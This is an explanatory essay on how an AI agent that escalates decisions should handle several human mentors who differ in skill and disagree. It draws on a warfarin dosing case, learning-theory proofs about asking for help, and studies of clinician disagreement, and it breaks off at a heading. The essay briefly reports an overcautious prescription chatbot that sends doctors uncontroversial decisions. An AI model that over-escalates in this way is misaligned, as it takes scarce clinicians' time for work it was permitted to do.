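# How an AI system should ask several human mentors for help when they differ in skill and disagree

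## What problem does an AI system face when its mentors disagree?

In escalation, an AI system hands a case, or a question about it, to one or more people before it acts. Engineers build escalation into systems whose mistakes could do lasting harm, hoping that a person will catch what the system misses. A mentor is a person the system can ask what to do. The term is used in learning theory, where Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved what an agent can achieve when it can consult one mentor who is sometimes wrong.

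An AI system in a hospital or on a moderation team has many possible mentors, who differ in skill, know different things about the case, and often contradict each other. Several fields bear on what the system should do when its mentors disagree. Learning theorists study when it is worth asking for help. Statisticians have ways to estimate how often each judge errs, even when nobody knows the right answers. Other researchers compare panels of experts with the best single expert. People who build datasets for AI have long had to deal with annotators who give the same example different labels.

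### A change of dose

In medicine, AI systems have begun to set drug doses. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared MODI, an app that gives insulin dose changes directly to people with type 2 diabetes (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*). The same month ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, named the teams that will build AI agents for heart failure. Between visits, these agents are to support patients autonomously and escalate to the human care team. The call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), also includes having them change existing prescriptions for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The chief medical officer of one of the winning companies says that in heart failure, one wrong adjustment can put a patient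 in the emergency department with kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm (quoted in Hodson, 2026, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*).

Suppose such an agent looks after a 74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. Her latest blood test suggests the dose is too low, and the agent proposes to raise it. It cannot tell whether that is wise, so it asks three people. Her cardiologist says the increase would be harmful, but her family doctor and the clinic's pharmacist say it is safe. The agent could lower the dose again next week, but nobody could undo a brain haemorrhage that happened before then.

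### What the agent has to decide

The agent must decide whether to ask for help, whom to ask, how many people to ask, how to combine their answers, and what to do about the patient in the meantime.

Asking for help takes time from people who are often scarce, and a system can ask too often. In Utah, a chatbot named Doctronic renews prescriptions, including those for blood thinners, and transfers patients to a doctor when a request needs more attention. According to Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, the chatbot has so far been too cautious and has often sent doctors uncontroversial decisions (Perrone 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

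Asking for help can also make the outcome worse. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) reports experiments in which Phi-4, a language model, could consult other AI systems. In the harder of two settings, Phi-4 alone got 63.4% of its answers right. When a quarter of the information was misleading, a majority vote of the advisers got 48.7%, while a method that remembered how reliable the advisers had been got 68.5%. When all the information was misleading, that method consulted in only 18% of cases, down from 85%, and still got 65.0%. A system that defers to whoever answers takes over their mistakes, and this plausibly happens with doctors too. The percentages do not transfer, because doctors are not language models with corrupted inputs.

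How much a mentor can add depends on how good the system already is. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a randomised trial, patients on AI-assisted dosing spent 72.0% of the daytime in the target glucose range, against 69.6% for patients whose physicians set the dose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finding no difference does not prove that the system is as good as the physicians. But if a system is about as good as its mentors on average, asking one helps mainly when that mentor knows something the system doesn't.

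The choice of mentor depends on skill and availability. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, according to ARPA-H, so the best judge of a heart drug may be unavailable. The family doctor may know less about the drug but more about the patient. ARPA-H will grade its agents on triage and require 85% appropriate decisions in the first year of the programme and 95% in the second.

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result about voting, a majority of independent mentors who are each right more often than chance becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that larger groups also disagree more often. If each mentor is right 80% of the time, the majority is right in about 90% of cases with three mentors and about 94% with five, but at least one mentor disagrees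 with the others in 48% of cases with three and 67% with five. A system that treats every disagreement as a warning will therefore get more warnings as it asks more people.

Then the agent needs a rule for combining the answers. A majority vote raises the patient's dose, while giving every mentor a veto or following the specialist leaves it unchanged. The agent can't tell from the three answers alone which rule is right.

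Leaving a patient's warfarin dose unchanged while the mentors disagree can be dangerous, because the current dose may be wrong. Too little warfarin can lead to clots and too much can lead to bleeding, as *A multi-factorial analysis of response to warfarin in a UK prospective cohort* explains. *A simple formula for predicting the warfarin dose in atrial fibrillation* gives a reported bleeding rate of 10–16% a year from incorrect dosing and a 64% reduction in stroke risk from warfarin's class of drugs. A patient whose dose is too low presumably loses part of that protection each day the mentors disagree.

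ARPA-H's design partly addresses this by adding a second AI system, an "overseer", to watch the first. The overseer has to assess the risk "from action or inaction", in the words of ARPA-H's call for proposals, and then either let an action proceed or route it to a clinician. It can also switch the first agent to a safe mode. This arrangement relies on a single clinician to decide. If three clinicians disagree, the agent needs an interim plan of its own, perhaps to hold the dose and repeat the blood test within days.

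### Reliability in numbers

Suppose the agent escalates 1,000 proposed dose changes over a year, and 50 of them would actually do harm. The base rate, the share of escalated cases that are harmful, is therefore 5%.

In what follows, a mentor's reliability means how often their answers are right. Measurement theorists instead call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it is correct, as *Data Annotation as Measurement* explains (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026). A mentor who makes the same mistake every time is reliable in their sense but not in the sense used here.

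The simplest measure of reliability is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. It hides a distinction that matters a good deal for safety, between missing a harmful case and raising a false alarm. Two further numbers keep them apart. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that a mentor calls harmful. Specificity is the share of safe cases that the mentor calls safe. For a mentor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the year looks like this:

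| | Mentor answers "harmful" | Mentor answers "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe cases | 95 | 855 | 950 |

This mentor gives 895 right answers, an accuracy of 0.895. A mentor who answered "safe" every time without reading the file would score 0.95 but catch no harmful cases, so accuracy can mislead badly when harm is rare. The base rate also affects how reliable a single answer is. Of the 135 cases that the mentor in the table calls harmful, only 40 are harmful.

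Log-odds are another way of writing a probability p, as the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.8 has about 1.39, 0.2 has about −1.39, and the 5% base rate has about −2.94. Statisticians like this scale because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Evidence with a weight of 1.39 moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second, independent piece of the same weight moves it to about 0.94.

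### Why mentors disagree

The cardiologist and her two colleagues may disagree because someone made a mistake, because they had different information, or because they weigh risks differently. Their three answers would look the same whatever the reason.

The familiar explanation for disagreement is that someone made an error, such as misreading a blood test or forgetting how warfarin interacts with another drug. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, and most of those who spoke of errors attributed them to good-faith causes such as fatigue or shortcuts. The remedies for error are all meant to improve the judgements or collect more of them, by giving more weight to people who are right more often, asking someone else, retraining people or no longer asking them.

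Mentors may also disagree because they have different information. For example, the cardiologist may know that the patient had a stomach ulcer in the spring, while the family doctor and the pharmacist do not. The example is realistic. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, raised the danger of blood thinners in patients who develop ulcers, and told Perrone that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. In the example, the family doctor and the pharmacist reasoned correctly from what they knew, but a vote would let them overrule the only mentor who knows about the ulcer. The agent should tell the other two about it and ask all three again.

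Mentors sometimes disagree because the question is unclear or because information is missing. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the instructions don't give annotators enough information, from impossibility, where the data don't. If one mentor takes "safe" to mean safe for the next week and another for the next year, the agent has to reword the question. If nobody knows how well the patient's kidneys work, the agent needs the result of a kidney test, which a fourth opinion can't replace.

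Mentors can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. Suppose all three put the chance of a serious bleed at 4%. The cardiologist will not accept more than 2% for a patient of this age, while the other two would accept 5% to avoid a stroke. More accurate estimates will not settle this, because none of them is wrong about anything a test could check. The agent needs to know whether the patient's, the hospital's, or someone else's tolerance of risk should govern the decision. This problem fits a category that Harvey and colleagues call identity, in which an answer may be fine in itself but come from the wrong person.

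Doctors do seem to differ in this way. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, 12 general practitioners and 12 endocrinologists compared an AI model's treatment advice with the guidelines. For one group of patients, the general practitioners were reluctant to change drugs because of the cost and possible side effects, although some of them agreed that the advice was medically sound. In *Assessing physicians’ agreement and the completeness of the decision aid ‘arriba Diabetes’*, general practitioners judged a program's advice on how intensively to treat diabetes in 152 consultations and found it inappropriate in 19. They gave a preference in 13 of those 19 cases, leaning towards tighter control of blood sugar in eight and looser control in five. Some of these doctors may have had information about their patients that the program lacked, so this is weaker evidence about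 values than it first appears.

In practice, the causes of disagreement overlap. Clinicians in *Clinicians' views and experiences of prescribing oral anticoagulants for stroke prevention* interpreted the evidence on blood thinners very differently. They were influenced by hospital physicians and patients, and defended their interpretations by citing the evidence selectively. Their disagreement came partly from differences in information, partly from differences in values and probably partly from error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts the causes of disagreement among annotators into the data, the task and the annotators themselves, also notes that these causes interact.

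Disagreements are hard to classify even after the fact. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, has categories for errors, differences in perspective, disagreements in name only (where both answers are correct), and disagreements that its makers could not fit into any type. In *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), assessors looked at cases where annotators had labelled names in a text differently. They attributed 10.5% of the disagreements in English to annotator error, compared with 41.5% in Danish and 67.2% in Bavarian. Part of that spread comes from differences in how the assessors classified disagreements in each language. For example, when a supermarket appeared as a destination, one annotator might label it a place and another an organisation. The assessors counted this as an error in Bavarian, but in English it would have counted as a change in the guidelines.

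Harvey and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that managers of annotation projects often treat all low agreement as error. Some managers rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them, which does not help when the disagreement comes from an ambiguous question.

An AI system could put the same case to the same mentor again after some time. Researchers whom Harvey and colleagues cite suspect that this can separate random slips, which should come and go, from values, which should persist. Of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of computational linguistics, only 56 report such a check. It would not catch a mentor with a settled false belief, who will repeat the mistake, and it is too slow for a patient who needs a dose today. When a decision is needed soon, it is quicker to share the facts with all the mentors first and see whether they converge.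 If they don't, the system can ask each of them separately how likely the harm is and how much risk they would accept.

### Three mentors, two answers

A simplified version of the warfarin case makes it possible to compare rules for combining answers. The agent proposes an action and asks three mentors whether it is "safe" or "harmful". The cardiologist, who has an accuracy of 0.9, answers "harmful". The family doctor and the pharmacist, who each have an accuracy of 0.7, answer "safe".

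The accuracies in this example are invented, and its assumptions are generous. The agent knows all three figures. Each mentor is equally accurate on harmful and safe cases, so sensitivity and specificity are equal. One mentor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and all three mean the same thing by "harmful". The example leaves the base rate unspecified because the right response depends on it. A real clinic could rely on few of these assumptions. It seldom has a record of how often its doctors are right, and doctors who trained together or read the same incomplete file tend to be wrong about the same cases.

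## What do proofs about asking for help assume about the mentor?

In the simplified warfarin case, the agent knew how often each mentor was right. Learning theorists have proved that an agent can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if it has no record of the mentor's accuracy and never finds out how risky its own actions were. The proofs assume a single mentor who always treats the same case in the same way.

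### One mentor and no second chances

In Plaut and colleagues' model, an agent faces a long series of cases. It sees a description of each case, then either acts on its own or asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. An action's payoff is the chance of getting through that case without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. A catastrophe here means any harm that nobody can repair, including a serious medical error.

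The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, because that product is its chance of never causing a catastrophe. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, so good results later can make up for an early mistake. In a product, even small risks compound, so an agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 cases has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

The agent never sees these payoffs. This is realistic, since a doctor learns whether a patient bled but not whether the risk was 1% or 5%. The agent therefore learns about safety only from the mentor's answers.

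Plaut and colleagues measure success by regret, which is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's on the same cases. If the mentor would have a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has 95%, the regret is 0.03. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which assigns one action to each case but need not be the best policy. Low regret therefore does not ensure safety if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application that has none.

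### When a few questions are enough

An agent that doesn't ask about every case has to reuse old answers in new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do so when the cases are similar, and call this local generalization. Write x for the current case, x′ for any other case, m(x) for the mentor's action in case x, and μ for the payoff. Then for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

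The left side is the safety the agent gains or loses in case x by doing what the mentor would do in x′. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two cases. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so an answer about one is a good guide to the other. The agent doesn't have to know L, but it must be able to tell how far a new case is from the ones it has already asked about.

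This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks about a share of cases that shrinks towards zero, there are environments in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly does. They divide the possible cases into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next.

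Suppose a million cases fall evenly into 10,000 such sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time in those. If L is 1, each wrong guess has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

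The outlook is much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. (The formal conditions limit how well the class can fit arbitrary patterns of answers and, for some classes, how far an adversary can choose the exact cases.) Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm for which both the regret and the share of cases with a question go to zero as the number of cases grows. It works as follows:

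1. The agent keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following, all with equal weight at the start.
2. In a small, random share of cases, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy on the list that would have acted differently.
3. In the other cases, it draws a policy from the list at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action this policy proposes.
4. It looks for the most similar stored case in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that case is too different, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the case.
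5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action without asking.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low. The agent acts alone only if the mentor did the same thing in a similar stored case, which keeps the harm from each mistake small.

The number of questions still grows quickly, roughly as T to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2) for T cases each described by n numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million cases described by one number each would take about 100,000 questions, with a regret of about 0.01. With ten numbers per case, the agent would ask about 720,000 questions and the regret would be about 0.5. A patient's file contains far more than ten numbers, so the theorem is more useful as proof that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient than as an estimate of how many questions a clinic should expect.

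### Actions that change what comes next

The model compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of cases, so it leaves out an important kind of harm, in which the agent's earlier actions make later cases worse. If the agent's dosing has already damaged a patient's kidneys, the model compares the agent only with a mentor treating a patient whose kidneys are already damaged.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) removes this limitation. The agent and mentor start from the same state and then act separately, and regret is the difference between the total rewards they collect. An agent that gets stuck in a low-reward state therefore keeps accumulating regret. Local generalization now has to apply to state transitions, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar state must give nearly the same probabilities for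 the next state. Under this assumption and the earlier ones about learnable policies, average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. A guarantee of avoiding catastrophe therefore holds at once for every payoff function that satisfies the inequality. The proof can then use one that measures how far the agent's actions push it towards states the mentor would have avoided.

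Plaut and colleagues say that the 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of the distance between states, and the agent must see the whole state and know which class the mentor's policy belongs to. The warfarin agent doesn't see the whole state if only the cardiologist knows about the ulcer. The cardiologist may then treat two patients differently even though they look identical to the agent, so her answers don't form a policy that the agent could learn from what it sees.

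An older design called Mentee relaxes some of these conditions but promises less. It comes from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), which first considers an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it ends up acting optimally in any computable environment. The paper proves that such an agent will sooner or later be destroyed, or lose the ability to do anything that could destroy it, unless the environment offers a way to get near-maximal reward forever. Mentee instead leaves exploration to a mentor.

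Mentee assigns probabilities to different ways the world might work and to different policies the mentor might follow. The more it expects to learn by letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero, because it starts with only a finite amount to learn, and that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

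Mentee may even outperform its mentor. Cohen and colleagues tested it in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with rewards and permanent traps, where the mentor knew how to avoid the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps and collected more reward on average than the mentor or three agents that explored for themselves. But its guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor starting from whatever situation Mentee has reached, so an agent that is already in a trap can satisfy it. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee explores safely but may not be safe overall, since it could generalize badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

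### Which mentor counts as the standard?

With several mentors, the definition of regret no longer specifies whose product of payoffs to use. The agent might try to match the best mentor, the average mentor or some combination of them. An agent that never sees payoffs can't guarantee that it will match the best mentor, even though that seems the natural goal.

Suppose one mentor always raises the dose, the other always leaves it unchanged, and the agent must do one or the other. In one possible world, raising the dose in the first case is safe and leaving it unchanged is catastrophic. In another, the reverse is true. The mentors give the same answers in both worlds, so the agent must behave the same way in both. If it raises the dose with probability q, it avoids catastrophe with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second. In at least one of them, its regret against the better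 mentor is therefore 0.5 or more, however many questions it asks. Both mentors satisfy local generalization, since each does the same thing in every case. To find out which is better, the agent needs outside evidence, such as a record of how often each has been right.

A clinic might instead treat whoever answers as "the mentor". Suppose the two mentors just described are the pharmacist, who answers on Friday, and the family doctor, who answers on Saturday. On Friday, the pharmacist tells the agent to raise a patient's dose. On Saturday, the agent sees an almost identical patient, for whom raising the dose has a payoff of 0.90 and leaving it unchanged, as the doctor would, has a payoff of 0.99. If the agent reuses Friday's answer, it loses 0.09. As the patients become more alike, the right side of the inequality shrinks to zero while the left side stays at 0.09, so no value of L works.

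The inequality holds again if we add the name of the mentor on duty to the description of each case and treat cases with different mentors as far apart. But the agent then needs a separate set of answers for each mentor, and it learns to copy the doctor on Saturdays, including the doctor's mistakes. Mentee assumes less, because it allows the mentor's choices to be random or to depend on past events. If the doctor and the pharmacist took turns at random, Mentee would guarantee that the agent does at least as well as that mixture, which might be much worse than the better of the two.

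### Two safe ways round an obstacle

Mixing advice from different mentors can also be dangerous, even when each mentor is safe alone. For example, a robot is in the middle of three lanes, with an obstacle two steps ahead in its lane. At each step it moves forward and may change to a neighbouring lane. One mentor always passes on the left, by moving left and then going straight, and another always passes on the right in the same way. If the first mentor answers at step one, the robot moves left. If the second answers at step two, they might say "right" because they always pass on that side. The robot would then move back into the middle lane and hit the obstacle.

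A majority vote can fail in the same way. Put the obstacle three steps ahead, and let three mentors each write down a plan:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lane at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor A | left | straight | straight | left |
| Mentor B | straight | right | straight | right |
| Mentor C | straight | straight | left | left |
| Majority at each step | straight | straight | straight | middle (collision) |

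All three mentors would avoid the obstacle, but they would swerve at different moments. At every step, two of the three say to go straight, so the robot follows the majority and hits the obstacle.

Something similar could happen with blood thinners. One doctor plans to stop warfarin and start another drug, while a second plans to continue warfarin at a higher dose. An agent that takes "start the new drug" from one plan and "continue warfarin" from the other gives the patient both.

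The robot could ask again after every step, so that the mentors can respond to where it is now. This works if every mentor gives safe advice in every position the robot could reach, including positions that only another mentor's advice would lead to. The robot can then take any mentor's advice at each step. But people know their own routes best, and the mentor who always passes on the right may never have had to think about what to do from the left lane.

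### Theorems with more than one mentor

Theorems about several mentors rely on a chosen standard for the right answer. Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012), in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, studied yes-or-no questions put to mentors with different areas of expertise. They acknowledge that there is no well-defined right answer to compare with when the mentors are inconsistent. They assume that each mentor has a hidden number Δ between −1 and 1 for each case and answers "yes" with probability (1+Δ)/2. A mentor with a Δ of 0.8 says yes 90% of the time, and one with a Δ of 0 says yes half the time. The mentor's confidence is the size of Δ, ignoring its sign. The standard is the average Δ of the most confident mentor and any others whose confidence is within a chosen tolerance of that mentor's.

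The choice of tolerance can determine the result. Suppose the question is whether the dose is harmful, and Δ is 0.8 for the cardiologist and −0.4 for each of her two colleagues. With a tolerance of 0, only the cardiologist counts, and the standard strongly favours "harmful". With a tolerance of 1, all three count, and their average is zero, which favours neither answer.

Dekel and colleagues proved limits on both the regret and the number of questions, but both limits grow with the number of cases in which the confident mentors are evenly split. They say that nothing can be done about those cases, so the guarantee is weakest where an agent with conflicting answers most needs it. Confidence in this model means only that a mentor answers consistently, so a mentor with a settled false belief would count as an expert.

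*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to tasks with many steps. The agent is given a rule in advance for combining the mentors' advice, such as following the majority or a mentor picked at random. The theorem limits how much worse the agent does than a policy that applies this rule at every step. If the rule leads into the obstacle, an agent that matches it perfectly will hit the obstacle too.

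Combining mentors can also work better than relying on the best one. Sekhari and colleagues tested their method on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with up to five artificial mentors. Each mentor acted well in one range of cart positions and at random elsewhere, so with two or more mentors, none could do the task alone. An agent that followed the most confident mentor at each step did better than the best single mentor. But the mentors' advice fitted together because they were all copies of one optimal policy, each with a different part left intact. Advice from doctors with different treatment plans might not fit together in this way.

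In both settings, the agent can recover from mistakes, because Dekel and colleagues treat each question as a separate prediction and Sekhari and colleagues restart the task in every episode. A partial search, which did not cover work from 2025 and 2026 on this point, found no theorem for settings with both several mentors and irreversible harm.

An agent can avoid mixing plans by letting one mentor direct the whole course of action. Cheng and colleagues (2020), as described by Sekhari and colleagues, assume that in every state at least one mentor would do well if put in charge until the end. The version that Sekhari and colleagues tested finds that mentor by running every mentor's policy in copies of the environment and comparing the results. Nobody can do that with a patient, but the agent could still ask the mentors to choose between complete plans, so that somebody has thought through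 the winning plan from beginning to end.

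## How often do qualified people disagree on safety-critical cases?

Dekel and colleagues' guarantee gets weaker with every case that splits the confident mentors evenly, so the frequency of such cases matters. The evidence comes mainly from people rating the output of chatbots and image generators, rather than from mentors advising an AI agent during a task. In two large sets of ratings, clinicians disagreed on roughly a fifth to a third of yes-or-no judgements. Agreement was much lower in some studies that used finer scales, and much higher in one that gave clinicians a detailed checklist.

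### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same answer. It can be high by chance alone. If two mentors each call a random 5% of cases harmful without opening the files, they will still agree on 90.5% of cases, almost always because both said "safe".

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

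Chance agreement is how often the two people would agree if each kept the same overall share of "harmful" answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The correction can be large. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three AI models sorted grading criteria into types and agreed 80% of the time. Chance agreement was 65%, so kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.43.

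Kappa has its own problem when harm is rare. Take two mentors who each have the sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 from the earlier example, and who make their mistakes independently:

| Base rate of harm | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50.5% | 0.49 |
| 5% | 81% | 77% | 0.20 |

The mentors are equally skilled in both rows. When harm becomes rare, raw agreement rises because most cases are safe ones, on which the two usually agree, but kappa falls. At the 5% base rate, the mentors agree on 81% of cases overall, but they split on 32% of the harmful cases and only 18% of the safe ones.

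Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. By convention, data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

When raters score cases on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. ICC(2,1) measures the reliability of a single rater's scores, and it counts a constant difference in strictness between raters as disagreement. It also falls when the cases are similar, for the same reason that kappa falls when harm is rare.

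### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the symptoms. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the responses.

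The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, making practice ratings and discussing their differences. Each then independently scored every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
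| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

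All eight intraclass correlations are poor. Four of the alphas are negative, but only the one for boundaries is clearly below zero. The boundaries factor covers how plainly a response states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help.

Differences in the psychiatrists' usual scores explain the negative alpha more simply and better than Jafari and colleagues' reading, which is that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. If one rater always gave 2 and another always gave 4, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rater's scores depended on the responses. Jafari and colleagues also note that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases.

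The correlations for harm are probably also low because there were few very dangerous responses to tell apart. The psychiatrists' average scores for severity and likelihood were between 3.9 and 4.8, where 5 means no harm.

Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement on each topic by how far the psychiatrists' scores lay from their average, in points on the five-point scale. According to the paper's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, however, responses that might reinforce hallucinations rank marginally first (0.602), followed by suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566). Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) ranks last (0.461). Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but comparing topics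 from opposite ends of a list of ten makes a low p-value more likely.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Psychiatrist A always asked first, "could this hurt someone?", and passed responses that avoided harm even if they did little good. B worried about the user who gets a safe but cold answer, closes the chat and doesn't try again. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the response said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

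Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree on principle about what an AI system should do, but the wording of the scale may have contributed to the disagreement. The description of a score of 2 begins with "No disclaimer", while a 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, where needed, a recommendation of professional care. A response that sends the user to a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Psychiatrist C looked for the disclaimer and psychiatrist A for the referral. If they had rated the two separately, they might have agreed on what each response contained and disagreed only about whether a disclaimer is necessary.

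The paper also describes C as consistently critical, strict about quality and quick to see harm, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. But on the published scale, a high score means less harm. C therefore saw the least harm of the three, unless C read the scale backwards, in which case the high scores reflect a mistake rather than a clinical philosophy.

### What three raters can show

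Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that trained experts can disagree this much after calibration, but not how often psychiatrists in general do. The confidence interval for the overall intraclass correlation is narrow (0.245 to 0.293) because there were many responses, but a different third psychiatrist could have changed the result. On boundaries, psychiatrists A and B differed by only 0.28 points on average, and C's ratings account for most of the spread.

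Each approach also has only one representative, so the study can't show whether C's strictness comes from culturally informed psychiatry or is particular to C. The psychiatrists explained their ratings after they had finished, and people can come up with principles afterwards to justify their habits. No one rated a response twice, so the study can't distinguish settled views from passing judgements, and experts can be inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

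Small panels can also miss disagreement. If 30% of all psychiatrists would call a response unsafe, three chosen at random will all agree 37% of the time.

The low agreement probably extends beyond these three people. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbot replies were, and their agreement was also low (intraclass correlation 0.31).

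### Can averaging help?

A system can remove some of this disagreement by measuring each psychiatrist's scores from that psychiatrist's own average. A psychiatrist who is always a point stricter than a colleague can still tell which responses are better, and this adjustment removes the constant difference between them. Jafari and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that neither averaging nor a larger pool of annotators can resolve the disagreement.

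On the boundaries factor, A gave a 4 and C a 2 to the same response 163 times. A's 4 is 0.18 above A's average for that factor, and C's 2 is 0.13 below C's, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.31 when scores are measured relative to their own averages. Across all eight factors, constant differences in strictness alone would put the scores about 0.33 points from their average, compared with the 0.52 that Jafari and colleagues observed. Subtracting 0.33 from 0.52 doesn't give the exact share due to other causes, but strictness is clearly a large part of the disagreement.

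The system has to correct each factor separately. C's overall average was 0.55 points below A's, but adding 0.55 to all of C's scores would raise C's average for severity of harm from 4.73 to 5.28, above the top of the scale.

The correction doesn't change how a plain average ranks the responses when every psychiatrist rates every response, as in this study, because it shifts all the averages by the same amount. It matters when different people see different cases, as they would in a clinic. Without it, a proposed dose could look dangerous only because the strictest doctor was on duty.

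Larger panels also give more consistent ratings. If a single rater has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k similar raters has an intraclass correlation of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For severity of harm, Jafari and colleagues report 0.19 for one psychiatrist and 0.41 for the average of three. By this formula, the average of ten would reach about 0.70. A second panel of ten would score the responses in much the same way, but both panels could still be wrong.

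No correction to the scores can establish where "good enough" begins, which an agent must know to decide whether to act. Because C gave nearly every response a 2, C's corrected scores contain little information about which response is better. They also lose C's main point, that almost none of the responses was good enough. Jafari and colleagues are right that averaging A's standard with C's may produce one that neither would defend.

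### Clinicians who agreed more

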